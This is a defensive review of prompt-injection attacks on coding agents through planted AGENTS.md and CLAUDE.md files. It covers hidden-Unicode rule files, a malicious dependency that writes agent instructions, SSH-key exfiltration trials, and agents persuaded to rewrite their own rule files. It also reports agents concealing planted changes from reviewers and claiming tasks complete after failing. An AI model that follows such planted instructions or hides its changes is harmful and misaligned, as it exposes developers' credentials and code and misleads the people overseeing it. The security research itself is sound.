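A planted instruction file also gives an attacker an advantage over a hostile web page. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman, et al., 2026) tested fake user messages placed in the output of an agent's tools. These messages work if the model mistakes them for messages from its real user. An attacker who writes an AGENTS.md doesn't need to impersonate the user, because the agent program itself presents the file to the model as guidance for the project.

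*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) reports an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md at the root of 6,006 of 22,854 popular, active repositories (26.3%). In 1,540 of the 2,388 projects with both files, CLAUDE.md points to AGENTS.md, so a single change to AGENTS.md often reaches Claude Code as well as other agents.

### The Rules File Backdoor

Pillar Security, a security company, gave an early public demonstration in March 2025 and called it the Rules File Backdoor. *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) describes a Cursor rule file that the researchers wrote to look like ordinary advice about web pages, but that also contained instructions in invisible Unicode characters. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes characters with no visible shape, such as those that control the direction of writing. People reading the file don't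 see them, but the model receives them with the rest of the text.

The researchers then asked Cursor's agent for a simple web page. The agent produced one that loaded a script from a site the attacker controlled, but it didn't mention the script in its reply. The researchers showed the same attack in GitHub Copilot.

This showed that the attack was possible, but the report doesn't include the number of attempts or the success rate. The invisible characters hid the instructions but not the resulting script, which a developer could have found by reading the page's code.

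An attacker could plausibly get such a file into a project, though. Developers copy rule files from public collections. At the time, GitHub's pull request page didn't show the hidden characters either, so a maintainer could approve a file without seeing the hidden text. Once the file was in the repository, it affected every team member's later sessions, and copies of the project often kept it.

Cursor told Pillar on 6 March that the risk was the users' responsibility, and kept that position after Pillar sent a more detailed demonstration. GitHub replied on 12 March that users are responsible for reviewing Copilot's suggestions. But on 1 May, GitHub (2025) announced a warning on its website for any file containing hidden Unicode text, and referred readers to Pillar's research.

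The warning helps people who look at the file on GitHub's website. The announcement doesn't mention any change to the text that Copilot receives, and someone who clones the repository and starts an agent may never see the warning.

### A dependency that wrote an AGENTS.md

An attacker can also create an instruction file after the developer has cloned a clean repository. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (April 2026) describes a test with Codex and a small Go program. The program depended on a malicious library that NVIDIA's researchers had written.

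1. A developer asks Codex to change the greeting that the program prints.
2. Codex starts work in a new, isolated environment, with the agent's internet access turned off.
3. The build runs the library's code, which checks whether it is inside a Codex environment and, if so, writes an AGENTS.md into the project.
4. Codex finds the file and follows it. It adds a five-minute delay to the program, along with a comment meant to keep other models from mentioning the delay.
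5. The model that summarises the pull request leaves the delay out.

The finished program in NVIDIA's example still printed the old greeting, so Codex had dropped the developer's request. The attack worked only against a reviewer who relied on the summary, because anyone who read the changed lines would have noticed both problems.

NVIDIA reported this attack to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. OpenAI asked how much it added to the risk of an ordinary compromised dependency, and whether reviewers would see the change. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that the attack doesn't significantly raise the risk beyond what compromised dependencies and existing model services already allow, and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this "a fair assessment" but argues that redirecting the agent adds a new dimension to the risk.

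OpenAI's reply is mostly right about NVIDIA's example. A library that can write an AGENTS.md can probably also edit the Go program next to it or put the delay in its own code, neither of which requires a model.

The reply is weaker in other situations. A library's author usually can't see the project that will use the library, but a model can adapt a harmful change to that project and give a plausible reason for it. NVIDIA made a similar argument to OpenAI in July. OpenAI's mention of model services suggests that the library could call a model itself. In this test, Codex supplied the model, and the library probably couldn't have reached another because the environment was offline.

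OpenAI also seems to assume that the dependency and the agent have the same access. Developers often run builds in a sandbox because they don't trust every dependency. If the agent can open pull requests or use accounts that the sandboxed code can't reach, a planted AGENTS.md gives the code an indirect way to use that access. The file may also outlast the dependency if someone commits it, although in NVIDIA's test it was a new file that Git wasn't tracking.

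The reply covers only attackers who can already run code. A contributor whose change to AGENTS.md is accepted, or a stranger whose repository someone clones, can add hostile instructions without a compromised dependency.

OpenAI could have reduced the risk with little effort by making Codex ignore any instruction file that appears or changes during a task, unless the user approves it. The library in NVIDIA's test could still have written its AGENTS.md, but Codex wouldn't have followed it. A few projects may generate their AGENTS.md during the build, but they could commit the file instead.

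### How often the attacks work

Nakibly and Babo cite earlier research in which poisoned rule files took over AI code editors in up to 84% of attempts. Studies from 2026 show how much the success rate depends on the model, the request and the attacker's goal.

Only some of these studies put the hostile text in an instruction file. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) and *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller, 2026) planted it in CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. *Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) put malicious code in a project's build and test files. *IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) used GitHub issues and linked documents, and in some attacks asked the agent to weaken its own rule files.

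| Study | Attacker's goal | Agents and models | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gadgil and colleagues | Add code that exposes the user's private SSH key | Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7, Codex with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 | 10 trials per model | Haiku 4.5 80%, GPT-5.2 30%, the other two 0% |
| Santos de Moura and colleagues | Make the agent write insecure code | Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5, OpenCode with Qwen 3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 36 tasks, each once without a file and once with each of two versions | Share of secure code changed by −8 to +6 percentage points |
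| Zhu and colleagues | Steal a secret | Codex with GPT-5.4 | 1,920 runs | 8.6% to 45.5%, depending on the task |
| *IssueTrojanBench* | Weaken the agent's rule files, among other goals | Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, with three models | 4,176 runs for all goals | 84.7% for rule files |

Gadgil and colleagues' result for the SSH key is encouraging because the two stronger models never complied, but ten trials is a small sample. An attack that works a quarter of the time would fail all ten times in about 6% of such experiments. Haiku's rate also fell from 80% to 60% when the researchers repeated the same first session in another experiment.

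The stronger models did much worse when the request looked like normal project guidance. In a second test, a file of project preferences included an instruction to install an old package version with known security flaws. Opus 4.7 installed it in 90% of trials and GPT-5.5 in 80%. GPT-5.2 never did, but only because it accepted the instruction without carrying it out. The researchers warn against comparing the two tests directly, because they also used different files. The agent loaded the SSH instruction automatically, but saw the package instruction only if it opened the preferences file.

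For each of 12 kinds of security weakness, Santos de Moura and colleagues wrote instruction files that subtly discouraged the checks that prevent it, without mentioning security. They then ran tests on the code the agents produced. The hostile files had no consistent effect. Code written with and without a hostile file differed in security in 30 of 204 comparisons, and the version without the file was the secure one in 15 of those.

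This doesn't prove that such files are harmless. The agents completed each task only once per version, and the researchers couldn't distinguish a change of fewer than six tasks from chance. They also didn't test a harmless instruction file for comparison. Still, their files were the only instructions in the repository and targeted the exact weakness in each task, which should have helped the attack. Perhaps a request for one concrete action, such as installing a package, is easier for a model to follow than advice that contradicts how it normally writes code.

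### What the agent tells the developer

An agent that follows a bad instruction can still warn the developer. In Santos de Moura and colleagues' tests, Claude Code named the instruction file in about two thirds of its final messages. In one message, it explained that it had left out some checks because of an instruction in CLAUDE.md, and warned about the resulting weakness.

With either model, OpenCode rarely named the file in its final messages, even when the model was suspicious. In 18 sessions, the model's reasoning described the file as an attack, but only four of the final messages named it. Suspicion didn't reliably improve the code either. Compared with the version written without a hostile file, the code became insecure in three of the 18 sessions and secure in two.

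A model may also refuse an instruction but leave it in place for the next session. Gadgil and colleagues checked whether planted text remained after sequences of three sessions. Opus 4.7 never exposed the SSH key, but the instruction survived all ten sequences. GPT-5.2 removed it every time, and GPT-5.5 removed it eight times out of ten. If a user switches from Opus to a cheaper model, perhaps because they are close to a usage limit, that model will read the same file.

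Haiku 4.5 also became more likely to follow the SSH instruction, doing so in 60% of first sessions and in every later one. By the later sessions, the project already contained code with the harmful lines, and Haiku seemed to treat them as the project's usual style. Deleting the hostile instruction may therefore not be enough if an agent has already acted on it.

### The user's request matters too

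Zhu and colleagues kept the attacks fixed and varied what the user asked for. They used 20 real projects in four programming languages and let Codex act without approval. The attacks succeeded in 45.5% of runs when the task was to run the tests, 24.9% when it was to set up the project, 14.8% when it was to add a feature and 8.6% when it was to fix a bug.

The agent usually opened the hostile file in both of the riskier tasks, running tests and setting up the project. When it did, the attack succeeded 51.3% of the time during testing and 26.4% during setup. The researchers think an agent inspects build files during setup but treats test files as something to run. Testing was riskier than setup for Codex with GPT-5.5, OpenCode with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, although Claude Code resisted the attack best overall.

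These rates don't apply to AGENTS.md, because an agent loads that file for every task and doesn't execute it as code. But they show that a single success rate for an agent can be misleading. A vendor could make its agent look about five times safer by testing it only on bug fixes instead of only on test runs.

Zhu and colleagues also gave some agents written security rules, such as not to run unverified code. The agents raised more alerts, but the attacks didn't clearly succeed less often, often because the alert came after the code had run. A warning in AGENTS.md is therefore unlikely to give much protection.

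### Getting an agent to rewrite its own rules

*IssueTrojanBench* covers the earlier step of getting hostile text into the instruction file. The user asks the agent to fix a GitHub issue that anyone could have written, and the issue contains instructions to change the agent's rule files. According to a published summary of the study, this attack worked in 84.7% of runs. The agents' own protections blocked none of the attacks, and every refusal came from the model.

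Many of the 4,176 runs repeated much the same test, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. The researchers made all 696 attack variants from six issues in two projects. Moving the hostile text within the issue or translating it into French didn't change the outcome, and five of the six ways to deliver it had exactly the same success rate.

Gadgil and colleagues got a different result in some early experiments, where showing agents outside text didn't easily make them overwrite their own instruction files. The user's request may explain part of the difference. If a user asks an agent to deal with an issue, following the instructions in it looks like part of the job. The two groups also tested different models.

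### Hostile files in real repositories

Laboratory success rates don't measure how many hostile files exist. The best count of something similar comes from Nakibly and Babo, who searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments, and the READMEs of the two million most-starred repositories, for text that agents can see but people can't. They found 43 attacks in the issues, pull requests and comments, about one in 3.3 million, and four in the READMEs.

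The study didn't examine AGENTS.md files. The READMEs it examined are probably the closest comparison, because a project's maintainers control both kinds of file, whereas anyone can open an issue. But the count would miss an attack written in plain, visible prose, which a careful attacker might use in an AGENTS.md.

Security companies report individual cases. Mitiga examined instruction files, skills, hooks and MCP settings over six months, and reported in July 2026 that it had found techniques for stealing users' prompts being used in practice. It also found more than 1,230 exposed keys and tokens, although many of those may have been exposed through carelessness. Tenable's *Your AI agent's config is now the payload* (2026) describes worms that spread by changing agents' hooks and rule files. Forever Security reported another case in October, involving an AGENTS.md in a customer's Downloads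 folder.

At least one attempt seems to have failed. In February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw, which Pillar Security notes described itself as an autonomous security research agent, attacked the automated build systems of several open-source projects. According to the personal security blog JankeSec, the account tried to use a CLAUDE.md file against one of them, ambient-code/platform, and Claude refused to follow it.

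These reports confirm that attackers use instruction files, but the companies reporting this sell security products and don't say how many harmless files they examined for each hostile one. On the published evidence, hostile files are rare. Developers who often open strangers' repositories have more reason to worry than those who work only on their own company's projects, who may never see one.

### Reviewing the file and revealing hidden text

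Code review is, at least in theory, the best match for the problem, because a reviewer who knows the project can judge whether an instruction makes sense and whether its author had a reason to add it. Karliner recommends reviewing instruction files as carefully as code, as do Santos de Moura and colleagues.

Review of these files may be rare in practice, since dos Santos and colleagues found little discussion of changes to them even in popular projects. Reviewers also can't test a paragraph of guidance the way they can test code. Review doesn't protect projects without reviewers or people who clone an attacker's repository. The AGENTS.md in NVIDIA's example never went through review because the library created it during the task.

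Developers should also check the code an agent produces. In Santos de Moura and colleagues' experiment, 80% to 92% of the code passed the projects' ordinary tests whether or not a hostile file was present. Those tests revealed little about security, so the researchers recommend separate security tests for code that agents write.

Showing hidden characters solves a smaller problem well, because it lets reviewers judge text they otherwise couldn't see. Instruction files rarely need invisible characters, apart from a few that some writing systems and emoji use. Visual Studio Code highlights hidden characters by default, and GitHub now warns about them.

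Removing hidden text before the model reads it would be safer still, because nobody would have to notice a warning. Nakibly and Babo tested this with HTML comments, which GitHub doesn't display on the finished page. They replayed the 43 attacks from issues, pull requests and comments against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of the attacks, but no model carried out any once the researchers removed the HTML comments.

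Removing hidden text from issues and pull requests can disrupt legitimate work, because projects were using about two thirds of the hidden text that Nakibly and Babo found there to coordinate their own agents. Removal is probably less disruptive in an AGENTS.md, whose author can write the instructions in the open. Neither removing nor displaying hidden text protects against hostile instructions that are already visible.

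### Scanning for hostile instructions

The simplest automatic scanners for suspicious text search for phrases that often occur in attacks. Nakibly and Babo found that this works badly on GitHub. They searched a month of issues, pull requests and comments for 3,721 phrases. After they removed the output of AI review tools and text by the repositories' owners, 123 matches remained, of which 116 (94%) were false alarms. Many of these came from people discussing prompt injection or testing defences against it.

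Workloft's *A daily scan for poisoned agent-config files* (2026) reports better results for a scanner the company built for its own projects. The scanner caught all ten hostile files that Workloft had planted and wrongly flagged three of 116 real files (2.6%). But Workloft wrote both the scanner and the hostile files, so the perfect detection rate mostly shows that the scanner catches attacks Workloft had anticipated. Workloft warns that the scanner could miss attacks written purely in natural language. Santos de Moura and colleagues' files would be a good test of this, since they contain no obvious security terms for a keyword filter to match.

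Attackers can also use software to refine hostile text. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that text refined this way succeeded in 79% of cases with five open models, compared with 15% for a hand-written version. Existing detectors either missed most of the refined attacks or raised many false alarms.

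A scanner with a false-alarm rate of 2.6% is manageable in one company, where it means reviewing three files, but would be useless for searching all of GitHub. If attacks were as rare in AGENTS.md files as hidden attacks are in READMEs, the scanner would flag about 52,000 harmless files among two million to find four hostile ones.

Santos de Moura and colleagues plan to test whether a language model could judge what a file asks for instead of matching phrases. Nakibly and Babo's experience suggests that the model would also need information about where the text came from. They used two models to classify hidden text, then checked whether it matched one of the repository's templates for new issues or pull requests. Without that check, they would have blamed the wrong person for 60% of the findings the models confirmed.

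### Change alerts and write protection

Workloft's scanner also stores a hash of each instruction file and examines only files that are new or have changed. This is useful because it reduces the number of files someone has to review and doesn't depend on recognising hostile wording. The scanner would probably have detected NVIDIA's AGENTS.md if it had run between the build and the agent's next step, but a daily scan would usually be too late.

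The first scan is the weak point because Workloft accepts whatever files are present when it creates the list of hashes, so a file that was already hostile counts as normal from then on. The company can also run the scanner on a newly cloned repository before an agent opens it, but the scanner then has no earlier version to compare against, so the result depends on its patterns.

Write protection blocks changes to configuration files instead of reporting them. NVIDIA recommends limiting which configuration files an agent can write, and using security software on the computer to protect AGENTS.md. The security software matters because a malicious library can change the file without using the agent's file-editing tool. A rule that blocks only that tool would have stopped many of the rule-file attacks in *IssueTrojanBench*, but not the library in NVIDIA's test. On GitHub, a project can also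 require a review before merging changes to the file, which protects the shared copy but not the one on a developer's machine.

The main drawback of write protection is that some people want agents to update these files, so that corrections carry over to the next session. Write protection would also have prevented the GPT models from deleting the SSH instruction. But agents don't reliably clean up their own instructions. In Gadgil and colleagues' package test, GPT-5.2 copied the harmful instruction from the preferences file into AGENTS.md, where every later session would load it automatically.

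A reasonable compromise is to let the agent propose a change and require the user to approve it. Opus 4.7 did something like this in another of Gadgil and colleagues' tests, when it flagged a planted instruction to recommend a particular credit card and offered to delete it. The agent program would have to enforce the approval, since a model that is already following a hostile instruction may skip that step. Requiring approval for changes also doesn't protect against a repository whose AGENTS.md was hostile from the first commit.

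## How models weigh repository text against the user's request

Once an instruction file is in the model's context, the model's training determines how much weight the file gets. An agent program can require approval before anyone changes AGENTS.md, but it can't force the model to rank the file below the user's request. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration". Claude Code puts a project's instructions after the user's own instruction file, but this order determines only where the text appears.

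The user's request is usually a tiny part of what the model reads. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) captured the first request that each of 1,886 releases of five coding agents sent to its model. In one request from Claude Code, the user's sentence made up 0.03% of the total. Most of the rest was instructions and tool descriptions that Claude Code had added. The researchers ran the agents in an empty folder. In a real project, the request would also have included the project's instruction files.

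### The instruction hierarchy

An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of a model's instructions, so that the model follows the higher source when two conflict. The idea goes back to "The instruction hierarchy", a 2024 OpenAI paper by Eric Wallace and colleagues. According to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), Wallace's team trained models to follow lower-priority instructions that are compatible with higher ones and to ignore those that conflict. The main purpose is to stop prompt injection.

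OpenAI sets out its current ranking in a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025).

| Level, from highest to lowest | Where the instructions come from |
|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Model Spec |
| System | OpenAI's other rules and its system messages |
| Developer | Whoever builds an application on the model |
| User | The person using the application |
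| Guideline | Defaults in the Model Spec that context can override |
| No authority | Tool output, quoted text, attachments and the model's own earlier messages |

If two instructions at the same level conflict, the one in the later message applies. OpenAI intends its models to work this way but acknowledges that they don't yet fully do so.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is less rigid. The model should give weight to instructions from its "principals", which are Anthropic, operators (who build products on the model) and users. It should generally trust them in that order, but Anthropic says this isn't a strict hierarchy, and operators can't take away certain things that users are entitled to. Documents, search results and tool results aren't principals. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, the model should take them into account as information but not obey them.

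### Where a repository's file belongs

OpenAI addresses this question directly. Tool output has no authority by default, but a user can delegate some to it without saying so. OpenAI gives the example of someone who asks a coding assistant to implement a feature. The assistant should act in line with AGENTS and README files and relevant code comments, because that is what the user would expect. It should still judge each instruction it finds:

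- If the instruction clearly has nothing to do with the task, ignore it.
- If the user clearly intends it and the risk is low, follow it.
- If the user might intend it but it could have serious side effects, ask.
- Otherwise, make a best guess and point out the uncertainty in the final answer.

OpenAI adds that an AGENTS.md in the current directory is probably more trustworthy than a text file in a downloads folder. The AGENTS.md that Forever Security found in October was in a Downloads folder, so it partly matches each of OpenAI's examples.

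The Model Spec discusses AGENTS.md as tool output, but Codex delivers it differently. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) reports that Codex puts the file in a user message, inside a tag that labels it as instructions. OpenAI gives plain text in a user message the user's authority, but treats text in XML, a format built from such tags, as quoted material with no authority of its own. It is therefore unclear whether AGENTS.md in Codex has the user's full authority or only what the user has implicitly delegated. The Model Spec wording described here dates from October 2025. UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions* links to a December 2025 version, so the details may have changed.

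Anthropic leaves more unresolved, because its account of principals doesn't mention CLAUDE.md or other repository files. A file written by a project's maintainers looks like a document, which would make its instructions information rather than commands. But Claude Code puts the file in a user message, and Xu and Wu quote an introduction telling the model to follow the instructions "exactly as written". The model could reasonably treat them as endorsed by the user, or by Anthropic as the maker of Claude Code. Anthropic wrote that it would probably publish more detailed guidance for agents.

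### Delegated by the user or written by a third party

One reason to treat an instruction file as delegated by the user is that someone who asks an agent to fix a bug in a shared project usually wants the fix to follow the project's conventions. Many teams write these files so that users don't have to type those conventions into every request. An agent that gave the file no authority would be safer but much less useful.

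On the other hand, the user may never have opened the file. A stranger may have written it, or a contributor whose change nobody read closely, or a library may have created it during the build, as in NVIDIA's test. It is hard to say that a user has delegated authority to a file they don't know exists. If an email from a stranger counts only as information, there is no obvious reason for a stranger's AGENTS.md to count as more.

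Both arguments are right about some instructions. A user who starts work in a repository plausibly delegates decisions about its code, such as how to name functions or which tests to run, but probably not decisions about their credentials, their other projects or the agent's own settings. It therefore makes more sense to judge each instruction by whether the user would have delegated that decision than to give the whole file one status. OpenAI's four rules come close to this.

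Relying on the model's judgement is a weakness. In Gadgil and colleagues' test, even strong models misjudged the instruction to install a vulnerable package.

The two views mostly agree when the user has said something explicit, because neither a user's delegate nor a third party can overrule the user. They differ when the user has said nothing on the subject, which is usual because few people list everything the agent shouldn't do.

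### What models do when instructions conflict

Under the AGENTS.md convention, the user's request takes precedence over the file. Mintlify, a documentation company, writes that this is always the case, but the experiments suggest that it sometimes isn't.

*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que et al., 2026) tested which sources models follow when instructions conflict, using four pairs of contradictory rules. The researchers put the two rules of each pair in different places, such as the system prompt and a project file, and swapped them in half of the 916 runs so that a model's preference for one rule wouldn't distort the result. System prompts, project files and user requests tied for first, with an average rank of 2.22. Tool descriptions came next at 3.78, and skill descriptions were last at 4.56.

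On average, the user's request had no advantage over the project's file. The test was small, covering nine older models, and only six of them individually produced this exact order. The result is still poor, because under the convention the user's request takes precedence.

*Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a July 2026 study by Yang, He and Zhou that found a quite different result for open-source projects' rules on AI contributions. Four models never complied with rules that required rejecting a contribution, even when the researchers put the exact rule in the prompt. Perhaps models accept project rules about how to do a task much more readily than rules that would stop them from doing it, but neither study tested that explanation.

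Xu and Wu tested whether coding agents follow an instruction file or the project's existing code when the two conflict. They built 40 small Python projects in which an outdated instruction file asked for one convention, such as printing messages, while all the code used another, such as a logging tool. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol then added a feature to each project. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%.

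Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex mentioned it in only two of 80. In 20 runs it rewrote existing code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

Xu and Wu attribute this to the instruction hierarchy, because the file reaches the model as an instruction and the code reaches it as tool output. That explanation fits the results, but they didn't test it by delivering the same file as tool output. A simpler explanation is also possible, since the file contained explicit requests and the code contained none. A model that follows any clear request would have behaved much the same way.

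An instruction file can also interfere with a request that it doesn't contradict. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) gave four agents a one-page rules file and checked their work with hidden tests. One agent's score fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it, because the agent had added a requirement that wasn't in the task. It still reported the task complete. The other three agents' scores moved by less than 2.5 points.

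### Position and wording

OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* says that files closer to the working folder override earlier guidance "because they appear later in the combined prompt". This rule is useful only if models reliably favour what they read last, and the evidence suggests they don't. In Huang and colleagues' test, the user's request came last in the prompt but only tied for first place. Tsuchida and colleagues cite a May 2026 study by McMillan in which neither a rule's position in the file nor the presence of conflicting rules changed how often agents complied.

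The other half of Xu and Wu's experiment supports the same conclusion. They repeated every project with one extra sentence in the user's own instruction file, which the model reads before the project's file. The sentence told the agent to follow the existing code whenever it disagreed with the documentation, and to report each disagreement. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and Codex stopped rewriting existing code. A clear statement about which source takes precedence was enough to change these choices, even though the model read it before the project's file. Neither Xu and Wu nor Huang and colleagues compared two nested project files, so OpenAI's explanation could still hold in that narrower case.

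The wording of a rule strongly affects whether some models follow it. Tsuchida and colleagues added one harmless rule to the instruction files in 86 coding tasks, requiring a short marker comment in every Python function the agent added or changed. They worded the rule in four ways and counted a session as compliant only if every such function had the comment.

| Wording of the rule | Claude Code with Opus 5 | Claude Code with Sonnet 5 | Qwen Code with gpt-oss-120b |
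|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ("Add the comment...") | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% |
| Direct, with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% |
| Conditional ("If you add or modify...") | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% |
| Prohibition ("Never add or modify... without") | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% |

Nothing in the task contradicted the rule, so these failures show that a model can rank a source highly and still fail to follow its instructions. Sonnet 5's result for "never" is a concern for developers, who often use that word for their most important rules. However, the researchers tried only one sentence per style, and the "never" sentence used a prohibition to request an action. A plain ban, such as "never delete this folder", might work better.

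### What training has improved

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's recent attempt to train models to follow the instruction hierarchy more reliably. According to the paper, this is difficult because a model may fail either because it ranked the sources wrongly or because it couldn't follow the instruction at all. The model may also learn to refuse too much as a shortcut. OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini on examples of conflicting instructions, including adversarial ones generated during training.

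The model's average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, cutting failures by almost two thirds. Unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, with little loss of ability elsewhere. The model also reached the top of an internal test of prompt injection against agents, but that test uses a fixed set of attacks, while a real attacker can keep changing the text until something works.

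These gains may not carry over to AGENTS.md. Hierarchy training teaches a model to give less weight to instructions in tool output, but Codex and Claude Code deliver the repository's file in a user message. A model that learned the hierarchy perfectly could therefore be more likely to follow a hostile AGENTS.md than one that learned it less well. To avoid this, agent developers would have to label the file as the project's text, and model developers would have to train on cases where text with that label conflicts with the user's request.

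A model can't infer who wrote a piece of text from the message's role alone. In the Claude Code request that Paixão and colleagues reproduce, the list of skills appears in a system message after the user's prompt, while other text from the agent's maker appears in user messages.

### An example: no new dependencies

Suppose Ana asks her agent to add due dates to the payments code and tells it not to add any new dependencies. In their instruction file, the maintainers tell agents to install a particular date library for all work with dates. Ana wants a small change and the maintainers want consistent code, so neither has hostile intent.

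| Documented rule | What it implies |
|---|---|
| The AGENTS.md convention | Ana's request overrides the file, so the agent doesn't add the library |
| Model Spec, if the file has the user's authority | Ana's request comes in a later message, so the agent doesn't add the library |
| Model Spec, if the file has only delegated authority | Ana can't have delegated a choice she has just ruled out, so the agent doesn't add the library |
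| Claude's Constitution, if the file is a document | The file is only information, so the agent doesn't add the library |
| Claude's Constitution, if the file speaks for the operator | Unclear, because operators usually rank above users but not always |
| Loading order in Codex and Claude Code | No answer, because it covers only the files |

Nearly all the rules favour Ana. The agent should probably write the code without the library and mention in its final reply that the project's file has an instruction to use it. Ana can then change her mind or discuss it with the maintainers. Going by Xu and Wu's results, Claude Code would probably mention the conflict, and Codex probably wouldn't unless Ana asked it to.

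The answer changes if Ana saves the same rule in her user-level instruction file instead of typing it. According to OpenAI's Codex documentation, the maintainers' file then takes precedence because it comes later. OpenAI's sample user-level file has a milder rule that tells the agent to ask for confirmation before adding new production dependencies. That rule is easier to reconcile with the project's, since the agent can ask Ana first and install the library if she agrees.

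A model could therefore follow the project's line over a ban in Ana's file, even though it would follow the ban if she stated it in the chat. If she cares about the rule, she should repeat it in her request. She could also state in her own file that her rules on dependencies take precedence over the project's. Xu and Wu's sentence worked in a similar way, though on a different kind of conflict.

### What an unreliable ranking can contribute

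Current models usually follow most rules. *OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checked eight models against about 33 requirements per coding task. The requirements came from system prompts, project files and other sources that didn't conflict. The models met 80% to 86% of the requirements on average, but met all of them in only 10% to 28% of tasks. Newer models may do better, although Opus 5 still missed the marker comment in more than a fifth of sessions.

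An agent that follows a style rule most of the time is still useful. If it uses the wrong indentation in one file out of ten, a formatter or reviewer can correct that file, and the other nine still save work. The average compliance rate is what matters, and a better model or a clearer instruction improves it. In a project that uses Git, developers could recover even the code that Codex rewrote in Xu and Wu's experiment, as long as someone noticed the failing tests.

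A low average failure rate is much less reassuring for irreversible actions, such as sending a password to a stranger's server or deleting the only copy of some data. If the model follows the wrong source with probability p in each conflict, and the conflicts are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n conflicts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 1% failure rate would be excellent by the standards of these studies, but it gives about a 63% chance of at least one failure over 100 conflicts.

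Real failures aren't independent, and an attacker makes this worse. An attacker can test different wordings in private and publish the one that works best, whereas ordinary conflicts like Ana's aren't tailored to the model. One success may be enough for the attacker, and the same text can reach everyone who clones the repository.

Models don't seem to follow prohibitions much more reliably than other rules. Huang and colleagues found that 12 models had a violation rate of 20.8% for rules that banned an action or set a maximum, and 23.8% for rules that required an action or set a minimum. Another model judged most of these cases, and its verdicts often differed from a second judge's, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Many of the rules also concerned things like code style and output format, and a model may take more care before it deletes a database. OpenAI asks for that extra care in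 its Model Spec, but a model has to learn it, just as it has to learn which instructions take precedence.

The learned ranking is still useful because it covers requests that no program could list in advance. A model can often identify which instructions in a paragraph of prose are relevant to the user's task, which a settings file can't do. It can also report a conflict to the user, as Claude Code did. Both abilities reduce the number of bad actions the agent attempts. For those that can't be undone, the agent program should block the action or ask the user, regardless of which text led the model to attempt it.

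## How to order administrator, user and project configuration

An agent program can block dangerous actions whatever the model has read, but it takes its list of blocked actions from settings files, and those files can disagree. Letting a project's value override the user's, as Claude Code does, works well for choosing a model but badly for security, because it would let a stranger's repository override the settings of the person whose machine is at risk. Some older systems, and parts of Claude Code, therefore use a different rule for permissions.

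### Preferences and permissions

A preference is a choice among options the user could accept, such as which model to use, how to indent code or which tips Claude Code shows while it works. A permission determines what the agent can read, run or contact. One way to tell them apart is to imagine the worst value a stranger could choose. A stranger who controls the tips can annoy Ana, but one who controls the list of commands that run without her approval could take her credentials.

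There is good reason to let a project's configuration override preferences, since contributions to its code should follow its style. This reason doesn't extend to permissions, because Ana is the one harmed if the project is careless or malicious. A less trusted source should therefore be able to narrow the permissions a more trusted one allows, but never widen them.

You can't always tell from a setting's name which kind it is. The address for model requests looked like a preference until researchers used it to collect API keys. Sometimes two values of the same setting are of different kinds. Anthropic's settings reference for Claude Code describes a key for the default cloud environment. A repository can override the user's choice with an environment that Anthropic hosts, but Claude Code ignores the value if it names a self-hosted environment, so that a committed file can't send the user's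 sessions to a self-hosted environment the user didn't choose.

### How CSS gave readers a veto

The designers of CSS, the language that controls how web pages look, had to settle a similar conflict in the 1990s. A page's author supplies a style sheet, the user may have one too, and the browser has its own defaults. CSS-Tricks quotes Håkon Lie, a co-creator of CSS, as writing that in a conflict "the user should have the last word".

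In CSS1, published in December 1996, page authors and readers could both mark a rule as important to raise it above ordinary rules, but if both did so, the author's rule applied. A page could therefore override the large type or strong contrast that a reader with poor eyesight might need.

In December 1997, Jon Gunderson suggested that browsers should be able to ignore the author's style sheets and use the reader's. Lie (1997) replied that the browsers of the time at most let readers turn off all style sheets, in a menu that was hard to find. Lie also wanted simple controls for readers, but thought their choices should always go through the same precedence system as everything else.

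CSS2 did this in 1998 by reversing the order for important rules only. McCathieNevile (2001), who worked on accessibility at the web standards body W3C, credits the change to an accessibility review and gives the resulting order, highest first:

1. the reader's important rules
2. the author's important rules
3. the author's ordinary rules
4. the reader's ordinary rules
5. the browser's defaults

In an example from W3C's *Assigning property values, Cascading, and Inheritance* (1998), a reader marks rules for a small indentation and italic type as important, and these override the author's conflicting rules, which are also marked important. The reader's rule for 18-point text isn't marked, so the author's 12-point rule applies. Jacobs and Brewer (1999), in *Accessibility Features of CSS*, explain that being able to override the author's rules matters to people who need large fonts or have to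 avoid certain colour combinations.

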